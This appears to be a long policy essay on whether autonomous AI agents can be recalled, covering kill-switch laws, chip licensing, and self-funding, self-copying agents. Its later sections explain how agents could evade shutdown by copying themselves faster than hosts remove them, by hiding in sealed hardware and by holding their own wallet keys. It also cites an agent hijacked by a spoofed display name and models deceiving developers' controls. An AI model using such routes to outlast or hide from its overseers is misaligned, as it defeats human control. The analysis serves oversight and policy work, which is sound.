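Stopping a chip halts any model running on it, including an open-weight one, without cooperation from the agent or the model's developer. This is the broadest stop point available, but also one of the clumsiest, because one set of chips may serve thousands of customers. A simple license can't cut off the web-design firm without also cutting off a hospital that uses the same chips. The agents' programs, which run on ordinary servers, would keep running. A license also can't stop chips that were sold without the module, or models small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

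The other physical controls also have gaps. Export controls determine who may buy a chip, but they cannot stop one that is already running. Cutting a building's power stops all the computers there, but only those.

A licensing system also needs someone to decide on renewals. Automatic renewal, like an agent's heartbeat signal, would not show human consent, and officials deciding renewals themselves would need evidence about what each data center is doing.

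### Stopping duties in current law

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures, a Vietnamese law and a Californian one. Three of these, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, concern a running AI system. The other four require suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it. None of the forty covers the servers, chips or power supply, and none specifies who may allow a stopped system to restart.

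**European Union.** Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply a high-risk system to design it so that a human overseer can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". If a business using the system has reason to think it presents a risk, even when used according to its instructions, Article 26(5) requires the business to suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Under the 2024 text of the Act, most high-risk duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

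No public authority may press the stop button or order the overseer to press it. National authorities can order a recall, which may include disabling a system already in use, but the company can have up to fifteen working days to comply. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

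Perez points out that the duty to act can also move away from the party able to act. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes over the supplier's duties, even if the company that trained the model still runs it. Articles 14 and 26 probably would not apply to the web-design firm, because building websites is not a high-risk use. If its agents began to screen job applicants for clients, both articles would become important.

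Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. This is one of only two triggers in the survey that are based on risk and don't depend on the company's own judgment. But the science minister may only recommend the technical capacity for an emergency shutdown, so an agency could order a shutdown that the recipient can't carry out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

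Vietnam's AI law has been in force since March 2026, and Perez considers its division of responsibility the most complete of any national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension.

**United States.** California's binding provision requires a company to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made. California and New York also require developers to report certain incidents, including a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, but receiving these reports gives officials no authority to stop the model. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. In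 their own policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to delaying or withholding models in some circumstances, but none of their frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would be the first American law to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In their text, dated July 13, a company is covered if it meets three conditions:

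- it operates an AI system whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, or a product that incorporates one
- it gives others access through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar
- it and its affiliates took in at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year

The Secretary of Homeland Security would review these definitions every year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

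A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of these, in proportion to the danger, after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. A covered incident is any of the following events outside structured testing: the system sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction; it hides an action, intention or capability from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage; or it enters a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

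The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order, which officials would verify. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At the maximum fine, a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days, though a much larger one might be able to afford the fine.

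The sponsors describe a wider power than their bill grants. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) mentions orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", and Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, likewise wrote of models that put human life or the economy at risk. But the bill's text requires an incident that has already happened, so it would probably not have authorized the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The government was responding to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, not to anything the models had done.

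The drafting has other weaknesses. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, long enough for the web-design firm's 40 agents to take 8.6 million actions at their usual pace. A violation caused by a "technical defect" would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovery. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed when it was ordered to stop its agents might be able to claim that exception, even though the law is meant to prevent such failures.

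The web-design firm, with $144,000 in yearly revenue, would not be a covered company, but its model provider probably would. After a covered incident, the Secretary could have the provider suspend only the firm's account, which would be a far better fit than withdrawing a model worldwide.

The sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9917. The House sent it to the subcommittee on cybersecurity, and it had not become law by early October, when Perez reviewed it. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

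### Abuse and mistaken shutdowns

A government with the power to stop AI companies could also use it to punish them. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warns in its headline that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". But *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) argues that a dedicated law would restrict officials as well as empower them. The government has already used trade law to take models offline, and it had no thresholds to follow and no option milder than a shutdown with worldwide effects.

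Lieu is right that a law with limits is better than improvisation, but the limits in this bill are loose. The Secretary would have to consult two other senior officials and report to Congress. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't reply within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" covers many ordinary malfunctions, so an official who wanted a pretext might easily find one. The order would have no expiry date and no conditions for lifting it, both of which Perez would require.

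Courts are an uncertain protection too. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because it treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government withdrew the order and issued a new one with the same effect. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

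Even a well-meant stop can do great harm if nobody has planned for what follows. In July 2013 a fire broke out in the lead locomotive of an oil train parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its breakers, as railway instructions directed. That left no engine running to keep the air brakes charged. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing forty-seven people. An agent that balances a power grid or schedules operating rooms might likewise be preventing harm that would occur if it were shut down.

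Perez replies that the law must weigh both the risk of stopping too much and the risk of stopping too little. Aviation shows one way to do this. When the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. The planes returned to service only after the regulator had specified the corrections each one needed. Sometimes no halt is necessary. A 2023 US recall of two million Teslas was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and all the cars stayed on the road. The House bill does direct the Secretary to consider slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving its users to a backup, and to take account of the danger to critical infrastructure.

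### Who may give the command

Perez describes a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger asked it to. The stranger had only changed a display name to match the owner's. An agent that obeys any plausible stop command is as easy for a stranger to hijack as it is for its owner to stop.

Attackers can also disable a stop mechanism. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. The attackers had built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. The operators found out only because the malware accidentally shut the plant down.

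Having several stop points makes a legitimate shutdown more reliable, but it also makes a malicious one more likely, because an attacker needs to fool only one of them. If either the model provider or the host can halt the web-design firm, and each has a 1% chance a year of acting on a fake order, the chance of a malicious shutdown is about 2% a year, instead of 1% with a single stop point. An ambulance service might therefore want two separate officials to confirm a full shutdown.

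Perez would have each site verify who issued a command and whether that person may order that intervention. This check has to happen outside the agent, which might misjudge a command or reject a valid one. An ordinary digital signature can prove that an order came from the agency's key. Keeping an up-to-date list of who may order what is harder. The list has to work across companies in several countries, and a night-shift engineer at a hosting company has to be able to check it in a minute.

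### Foreign hosts, open weights and the British refusal

In Britain, some legislators tried to add a power to stop AI systems to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), an amendment by the MP Alex Sobel, would apply when a minister had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system run from a data center was helping to compromise important networks. In the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

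The UK government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" on September 11, 2026. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). The reasoning, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it stayed available elsewhere or somebody abroad developed a similar one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the decision understandable. He thinks one country's switch would be largely ineffective unless the providers and the whole infrastructure took part, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

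This is a good argument against relying on a national switch to rid the world of a model, but a weaker one against Sobel's proposal, which also covered data centers. If agents running in a London data center were attacking a British hospital, shutting down their servers would interrupt the attack even if the same model remained on sale in Texas. How long the interruption lasted would depend on whether the agents had a copy running abroad. A local shutdown power is worth having against organizations that have not prepared for it, which probably describes most of them today.

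A few days before the rejection, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was open to narrower measures on national security. On October 19 the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Inspection would at least provide evidence on which to base a stop, though a foreign company might refuse to admit inspectors.

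Dependence on foreign suppliers also means that someone abroad may be able to cut off service. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that Britain had given foreign governments and companies an effective kill switch over its infrastructure. In a survey by the email provider Proton, 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. Both companies sell alternatives to the American giants, so they stand to gain from this worry, but Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June, on an American order, showed that such a loss can happen.

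Open-weight models are harder for the law to address. The House bill covers companies that provide access to a system, and those companies can cut off that access. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies, and no statute can change that. The bill directs the Secretary to consider how companies release their weights when updating its definitions. This might bring more developers under the law, but it wouldn't help them stop copies already released.

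Perez would move the duty down to infrastructure providers. A hosting company can shut down a server without knowing which model it runs, and a licensor can revoke a chip's license without knowing this either. But the server has to be in a country that will enforce the shutdown order, and the chip needs a lock that disables it when the license is revoked. If the web-design firm's agents moved to a host that ignored foreign orders and ran unlicensed chips, humans could only cut off the agents' money and their connections to everyone else.

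## The view that agents able to fund and copy themselves cannot be recalled

Humans can use credentials, shutdown orders and chip licenses to withdraw something that the agents need. On the third view, some agents will be able to replace whatever humans withdraw. An agent with its own income can pay a new host when the old one drops it, and if it has already copied itself to other machines, shutting down one machine interrupts very little. Qu, Zhao, Zhang and Song present this case as a warning in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They think such agents could appear soon because most of the necessary technology is already in use.

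Qu and colleagues assume an agent that keeps the goal its developer gave it, such as earning steady revenue, and changes only its methods. The agent would not have to rebel to get around a closed account, because it would treat the closure as an ordinary business problem and look for another supplier.

### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. It works without real-time human oversight (operational independence). It obtains and spends enough money to keep running without a fixed sponsor (resource autonomy). It can move, copy or restart itself on other machines (persistence), and it can change its strategy and tools when conditions change (adaptive capability).

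Their definition of persistence requires only that a shutdown by "any single actor" be difficult in practice. This is weaker than the claim that nobody can recall the agent, since a dozen companies acting together might still succeed. Perez wants to arrange that kind of cooperation through law.

An agent can have some of these properties without the others, so Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way to self-sovereignty.

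| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using a sponsor's accounts | The sponsor ends the program or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and earn at least as much as it spends | The host shuts down its machine, however much money it has |
| 3. Self-copying | Start copies elsewhere and pass on its keys, rules and memory | People remove copies faster than new ones appear, or a change in platform rules defeats its methods |
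| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and adopt new methods and code as conditions change | No single company or authority can |

The web-design firm earns enough for Level 2, but it is as easy to stop as a Level 1 agent because its accounts are in the sponsor's name. It would approach Level 3 only once its agents could run working copies of themselves with other hosts and pay for them.

### Earning enough to keep running

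An agent funds itself when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ Cinf + Ctool + Ccloud + Ctx + Cretry

E[R] is expected revenue. The costs, in order, are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and redoing failed work. Suppose the web-design firm's $9,000 a month consists of $5,000 for the model, $1,500 for tools, $1,200 for servers, $100 in fees and $1,200 for failed work. With revenue of $12,000, it passes with a surplus of $3,000, but a 60% rise in the price of model use would eliminate that surplus. These costs include no wages and no return to an owner, so agents could keep a business going that earns too little to support a person.

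A firm whose income fluctuates at random and only equals its costs on average will eventually have a run of bad months that exhausts its savings, however large they were at the start. To survive, agents therefore need to earn more than they spend on average, as well as hold savings. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent need not be profitable all the time or at every kind of work, because it could take only the jobs it does well or run only when it can make money. They accept that agents do not yet earn reliably over long periods, and they knew of no fully self-sovereign agent when they wrote in April 2026.

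### Copies made and copies removed

The second condition concerns copying. Qu and colleagues say that a line of copies can persist when

λspawn > λtakedown

where λspawn is the rate at which working copies appear and λtakedown is the takedown rate, meaning how fast people find and remove running copies. They do not work out the consequences, but a standard model of small populations, the birth-death process, shows what the inequality implies. In this model each copy has a fixed chance per day of producing another copy and a fixed chance per day of removal, regardless of what happens to the rest. The rates below are invented for illustration.

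Suppose an agent has 40 copies running. Each makes a new copy every ten days on average (a rate of 0.10 a day), and people remove each at a rate of 0.15 a day, so a copy lasts a little under a week on average. The expected number of copies then shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.05) each day, reaching 40 × e^(−1.5), or about 9, after 30 days. The copies are certain to die out eventually, but the chance that all of them have gone is only about 3% after 30 days, 50% after 60 days and 86% after 90 days. A regulator whose policy was working might therefore be unsure for two months whether it had failed.

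Now reverse the rates, so that each copy produces others at 0.15 a day and people remove it at 0.10. From 40 copies, the expected number after 30 days is about 179. But a single copy still has a good chance of leaving no descendants, because people may remove it before it has copied itself. The next thing to happen to it is removal with probability 0.4 (0.10 out of 0.25) and copying with probability 0.6. If q is the chance that its line dies out, then

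q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

since after copying there are two lines, and both have to die out. The smaller solution, q = 2/3, is the answer. For several copies, every line has to die out independently, so the chance is 2/3 multiplied by itself once for each copy.

| Running copies | Chance that the line eventually dies out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 20 | About 1 in 3,300 |
| 40 | About 1 in 11 million |

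Early removal matters most, because a removal effort too slow to contain 40 copies would still eliminate a single one two times out of three. Once there are many copies, a single raid rarely solves the problem. If investigators removed 39 of the 40 in one afternoon, and removal and copying then continued at their old rates, the last copy would rebuild the population one time in three. If they removed 30, the population would recover about 98% of the time. They would need to keep the takedown rate above the copying rate, so that the average copy produces fewer than one new copy before it is removed, which is the same test epidemiologists use for whether an outbreak will grow.

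The two conditions also constrain each other, because copying costs money. Each of the web-design firm's 40 agents earns a surplus of about $75 a month, or $2.50 a day. An agent that copied itself at a rate of 0.15 a day, or about once a week, would save about $17 between copies. If a new account, server and set of working files cost more than that, it could not sustain that rate. The new agents would also need work. For 179 agents to bring in the present $300 each, clients would have to pay nearly $54,000 a month, four and a half times the firm's current revenue. Copying rates are therefore likely to fall as the population grows, even if nobody interferes.

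### Copies with a common supplier

The one-in-eleven-million figure assumes that removals are independent. That is roughly true if investigators must track down each copy on a different machine, but badly wrong if all 40 copies use the same model provider, as the web-design firm's agents do. If the provider has a 2% chance of cutting them off in any month, the chance that all the copies stop within a year is more than one in five, even though the birth-death calculation makes extinction look almost impossible.

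A shared payment route or a shared wallet has a similar effect, but a slower one, since copies that have prepaid for their servers will run until that money is used up. Qu and colleagues describe three ways of handling the copies' earnings. In the first, each copy has its own wallet and keeps what it earns, which leaves the developer with no profit or control. In the second, all the copies pay into and draw from one wallet set up by the developer, who can hinder them all by withdrawing the money. In the third, each copy has a private wallet but must pay part of any surplus into a wallet it shares with the developer.

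They expect developers to prefer the second and third arrangements at first, because those bring in money. If so, many early self-funding agents will have a person who profits from them and whom a court can question, but only in the second arrangement could that person stop the agents by cutting off their money. In the third, emptying the shared wallet would still leave each copy with the money it needs to operate.

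Even if the agents used several providers or an open-weight model, the copies would still share some weaknesses, because they have the same code and habits. Allen and colleagues note that even distinct models tend to fail in similar ways, and that prompts designed to get around one model's safeguards often work on others. Someone who found one such weakness, for example a message that makes the agents stop working, might be able to use it against every copy, on any host.

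The calculation is also too optimistic in treating zero running copies as the end. A saved copy can sit on a disk for years without earning anything or showing up in any count. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* points out that an agent with an empty wallet is only bankrupt, and that anyone who later sends it money can revive it. To recall an agent permanently, humans would have to deal with its stored copies and anyone willing to restart them.

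### Public ledgers and sealed hardware

Ordinary hosting companies and banks can close an account when they choose. Blockchains reduce that power. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in common, following rules that none of them can change alone. It can hold money and programs called smart contracts, which the computers run as written. Once a smart contract is on the ledger, nobody can remove it unless its code allows this, so even its author may have no way to stop it.

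A blockchain cannot practically run a large language model, because every computer in the network would have to repeat each calculation. Allen and colleagues explain that heavy computing has to take place off the blockchain. An agent's money and fixed rules are therefore the hardest parts of it to stop, while the model that makes its decisions still has to run on a machine in somebody's building.

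A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that is meant to protect a program from the owner of the machine it runs on. The operating system, the cloud company and even the person who deployed the program cannot read or alter what is inside. The chip can also produce a signed statement of which program is running there, so that outsiders can check it. An agent can create the key to its wallet inside the environment, so that nobody else ever has it. Running large models this way used to be impractical. Since 2024, Nvidia has sold data-center chips that support it, and Allen and colleagues report that the protection slows a small model by less than 7% and a larger one hardly at all.

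The host can still switch off a machine with sealed hardware, but it cannot see what the agent is doing or take over its wallet. If the web-design firm's bookkeeping agent ran in sealed hardware, the cloud company could shut it down on request but could not look inside to find out whether it was sending false invoices. The sponsor could not recover the money either, and another copy that held the same key could keep spending it.

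The argument that nobody could stop such an agent, even if everyone involved wanted to, depends on combining these tools. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, describe markets where computer owners rent out spare capacity for cryptocurrency without asking who the customer is, and where an agent could move from one machine to another. If the machines are sealed, no owner knows what the program does, and each can remove only the copy on their own machine. No bank holds the agent's wallet, and the deployer has no key. The chip manufacturer could in principle help an investigator deceive the system, but could not easily stop a program that was already running.

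The agent's owner may also be dead, and nothing on a blockchain shows whether a wallet's owner has died or is asleep. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative fiction in which language models play some of the parts, imagines a standard, dated 2035, that would require every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. The standard needs a registry of deaths, which thieves corrupt to steal living people's agents. Finally, an agent hires people to pass identity checks for a fictitious heir and, through that heir, inherits itself. The story identifies a real weakness in rules that require a human sponsor on paper.

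Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in sealed hardware, and manufacturers gave up some protection against physical tampering to make the versions in today's servers faster. An investigator with physical access to the machine might be able to recover an agent's keys, but it would be unwise to rely on a flaw that the manufacturer is trying to fix.

Blockchain communities can also intervene, but with difficulty. The DAO, an investment fund in the form of a smart contract, went wrong in 2016, and halting it required a disputed change to the rules of the whole Ethereum network. The community was willing to make that change because the fund mattered to a great many of its members. It would be very unlikely to do the same to stop one web-design firm, so stopping the firm would be too difficult for it to count as effectively revocable.

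Agents are much easier to control where the blockchain connects to the ordinary economy. They mostly pay each other in stablecoins, which are tokens with a value fixed to the dollar. Allen and colleagues note that the two main issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so to enforce sanctions. Qu and colleagues are right that no one can disable a cryptographic wallet, but an issuer can make the stablecoins in it worthless to the agent. The agent could hold a cryptocurrency that has no issuer, but if its value fell by half, the agent might be unable to pay for its servers.

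*Agent Inheritance Protocol* expects control to move to this boundary, with issuers freezing tokens and services refusing to deal with an agent that no one can switch off. It compares this to quarantine, since the agent may keep running but has fewer and fewer ways to affect anyone. Regulators already concentrate on the exchanges where people change cryptocurrency into ordinary money. An agent that earned and spent only among other agents would seldom use these exchanges, though the economy open to it would be rather small.

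### Spore.fun

The best-documented attempt at self-copying agents is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a sealed-computing company, launched on December 25, 2024. Each agent issued a memecoin, a joke cryptocurrency whose price depends on attention. The agent promoted its coin on the social network X and used the proceeds to pay for its computing. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent produced offspring with slightly altered settings. If the coin didn't reach that value in time, for example within 14 days, the agent's program was meant to shut down.

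Hu and Rong studied Spore.fun from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced the agents' transactions and interviewed two of the developers. Copying worked every time an agent met the threshold. It produced thirteen agents: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 18, 2025, only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

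Hu and Rong say outside pressures ended the growth. Speculators' bots watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up each new coin the moment it appeared, which drove away other buyers. The coins also all depended on the same speculators, so a fall in the memecoin market would hurt every agent at once. Qu and colleagues also consider these agents fragile, because nearly all their income came from one source. Spore.fun met both of their conditions for a few weeks and then failed both, without anyone trying to remove the agents.

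It also relied on people throughout. The developers wrote one defense against the bots for the second generation and a better one for the third, and they had a kill switch for every agent. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who held an agent's coin voted on the traits of its offspring. All the agents used the same language model, and Phala says it hosted them on its own servers. X limited each account to 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number for developer access and could suspend accounts it judged inauthentic. Hu and Rong call these "stacked veto points" and conclude that sealed hardware did not protect the agents from the services above it.

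A later project has a similar weakness. Conway Research describes its Automaton software as an agent that copies and improves itself without needing a human operator, and adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), thousands of these agents were running by February 2026, and some used up $1,000 in server credits within minutes. That spending is not evidence of how much they earn. Their creator, Sigil Wen, was meanwhile buying more servers for the project's own cloud. Agents on that cloud share a host that a known person could shut down.

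### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is the most famous AI with money, and the least independent. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in New Zealand, built it in 2024 by training one of Meta's Llama models on his conversations with another AI. It posts jokes and manifestos on X. That summer the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and in October an anonymous account created a memecoin, $GOAT, based on one of its running jokes. As Walker (2025) recounts in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, the coin's total value passed $1 billion, and speculators sent Truth Terminal so much of it that its holdings were once worth tens of millions of dollars.

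Truth Terminal cannot post unless Ayrey takes part. It generates several possible replies, and he chooses among them. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he selects "branches" of its output and steers toward novelty. Before it endorsed $GOAT, he asked it several times what it thought of $GOAT, found every answer favorable, and approved the post. Ayrey told Walker that full autonomy would be easy to provide but "irresponsible". He has set up an organization, intended as a non-profit, to own Truth Terminal's wallets until the law lets an AI own property.

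Hu and Rong say that Truth Terminal ran its account autonomously and issued $GOAT itself, but Ayrey's account contradicts both claims. If he stopped approving posts, Truth Terminal would stop posting, but its fortune would remain intact. The case still shows that an AI can become rich without doing any paid work, because people enjoyed giving it money and expected to profit from doing so. A forecast of whether agents can fund themselves should therefore allow for gifts and speculation, though neither is a dependable source of income.

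### What a wallet adds

Allen and colleagues list it as a common misconception that an AI agent becomes autonomous once it has a cryptocurrency wallet. They distinguish two kinds of autonomy. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, and execution autonomy if others cannot tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither, and the operator can still turn off the agent's servers. A wallet does let an agent pay for things without a person approving each payment, which they call automation, but an ordinary bank account can do the same if the bank provides a suitable connection.

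This is a convincing answer to the view that the web-design firm escaped its sponsor's control when it acquired a wallet. It is less convincing as an answer to Qu and colleagues, who agree that a Level 2 agent may be rich and still stop when its host shuts it down. Their claim is about agents that use the money to run in many places at once. Allen and colleagues also take that possibility seriously. They call such systems "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" and treat it as an open research question how to detect and shut them down on infrastructure where no single party has the authority or ability to do so.

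The remaining disagreement is over how much outside control can achieve. Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies, platforms and governments can affect how common self-sovereign agents are but cannot prevent them from existing, since an agent can spread across providers and countries. They add that a few could do serious damage, as early computer viruses did. Both points are plausible, but an agent that survives on three obscure servers, with frozen stablecoins and no supplier willing to deal with it, is a much smaller problem than one that employs people and handles other companies' money. Humans might reasonably regard an organization as recalled when it can no longer do business, even if a copy of its software is still running.

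Since removal works best while copies are few, Qu and colleagues recommend acting before an agent spreads. Hosts could watch for unusual patterns of automatic server rental, which would raise the takedown rate. Services could charge fully automated customers more or ask for proof that a person is involved, which would lower the copying rate. Courts could freeze or seize an agent's funds, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. These measures would also burden honest automated businesses. The web-design firm might rent 20 servers overnight because it had won a large client, and the host would have to decide by morning whether this was a growing business or the start of a population of copies that would be hard to remove.

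## The view that either full autonomy or revocability must be given up

Supporters of revocable credentials and of legal stop points want organizations to be both autonomous and revocable. On the fourth view, this combination is unstable, because whatever lets humans stop the agents also limits what the agents can do or promise. Some people who hold this view would forbid full autonomy, while others would build agents that nobody can stop.

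How much full autonomy conflicts with revocability depends on what "full autonomy" means. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, call an agent sovereign if nobody can override it, so by definition a sovereign agent cannot be revoked. Operational autonomy does not rule out revocation, and the web-design firm already has both operational autonomy and an off-switch.

### Keeping agents below full autonomy

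In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for a limit on AI autonomy. They work at Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. They sort AI systems into five levels by how much the model decides.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything |
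| Router | Which of two or more fixed paths to take | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Which tools exist and what they do |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it is running |

They would rule out the last level, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. To reach this conclusion, they reviewed research, product marketing and news coverage and identified fourteen values that agents might help or harm, such as privacy and efficiency. They judged that risk grows with autonomy for nine of these values, including safety, security and privacy, and that benefits might grow as well for the other five.

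Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at code for security reasons. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can run, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might get around such a block in a way no developer foresaw. Guardrails have a similar weakness when it comes to safety, because they cover only what their designers thought of, and steps that each look harmless may do harm in combination. Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when warning computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error.

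Mitchell and colleagues see "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also opposes full autonomy. But Mitchell and colleagues did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm, and their conclusion does not fit well with their expectation that, for five values, benefits grow as autonomy increases.

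The line is also in an odd place for anyone concerned with revocability. The web-design firm's agents write and run code, so even one that tests a page in an isolated folder seems to belong at the top level, though it is easy to stop. A multi-step agent with ready-made tools for renting servers and copying files could spread to ten hosts without writing any code. Restricting the actions that make an agent harder to stop would be more useful.

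### What approval would cost

What an organization loses under such limits depends on which decisions people keep. If people had to approve every action by the web-design firm's 40 agents, and each approval took ten seconds, the firm would need 67 reviewers on duty day and night. Its surplus of $3,000 a month would not pay for even one reviewer. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which favors independent agents, argues that human oversight becomes "physically impossible" with millions of them. That is nearly right if people must check every action, because a million agents this busy would need about 1.7 million reviewers on duty at any moment.

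Requiring approval for only selected actions is much cheaper. Suppose a person checks one action in 10,000, or about 58 a day, and spends a minute on each. At $25 an hour, this costs about $720 a month, roughly a quarter of the surplus, and the agents do everything else at full speed. A million agents in firms of this size would need about 3,000 full-time reviewers, which is a lot of people but feasible.

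The sponsor could require approval only for actions that give the firm a new way to keep running, such as opening an account, renting a server, creating a key or moving savings to a wallet. A web-design firm might do these things only a few times a week, so this rule would preserve most of the benefit of autonomy. The main drawback is delay. If the firm's host failed at 2 a.m., the agents could not switch to another until the sponsor woke up. But letting them switch without approval would also let them keep the firm running after a shutdown, so autonomy and revocability do conflict here. The delay would matter little to a web-design firm but could be serious for one that defends hospitals against hackers.

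Approval works only if the program can detect the actions it should hold back. An agent that can write its own code might open an account through an ordinary web form, and the program would record only that it had run a script. This justifies Mitchell and colleagues' concern about code, and a sponsor would need to restrict which sites the agents' code can reach. Human control also depends on who gives the approval. *TRUST* (2026) describes agents that do routine work freely but need permission from an auditing network for sensitive operations. That may prevent mistakes without slowing the agents much, but it doesn't put a human in charge.

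### Promises that no owner can break

Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed thirteen people who had deployed agents on blockchains and on hardware sealed so that even its owner can't interfere. They also studied ten recorded talks. They found that the main motive for deploying agents this way was distrust of people. The creators of a new cryptocurrency, for example, often keep a large share and may sell it all at once, leaving other buyers with almost nothing. If only the agent has the key to that share, the creators can't sell it.

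Another motive was to resist censorship. The company that runs an ordinary agent can edit or silence it, and so can the model provider. An agent that neither could control could, for example, keep publishing an archive of corruption cases after officials had threatened its founder. Some participants also wanted policies to outlast the people who set them. One said, "People come and go, but an agent can keep executing the policy."

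Hu and colleagues observe that a kill switch would defeat the purpose of such an agent, because it would return control to a person. Whoever can stop the agent can also threaten to stop it unless it breaks its promise. This is the best reason for giving up revocability. However, Hu and colleagues show only why builders want such agents, and leave open whether users are better off with them. They also found many of their participants through other participants, and several participants run companies that sell the necessary technology.

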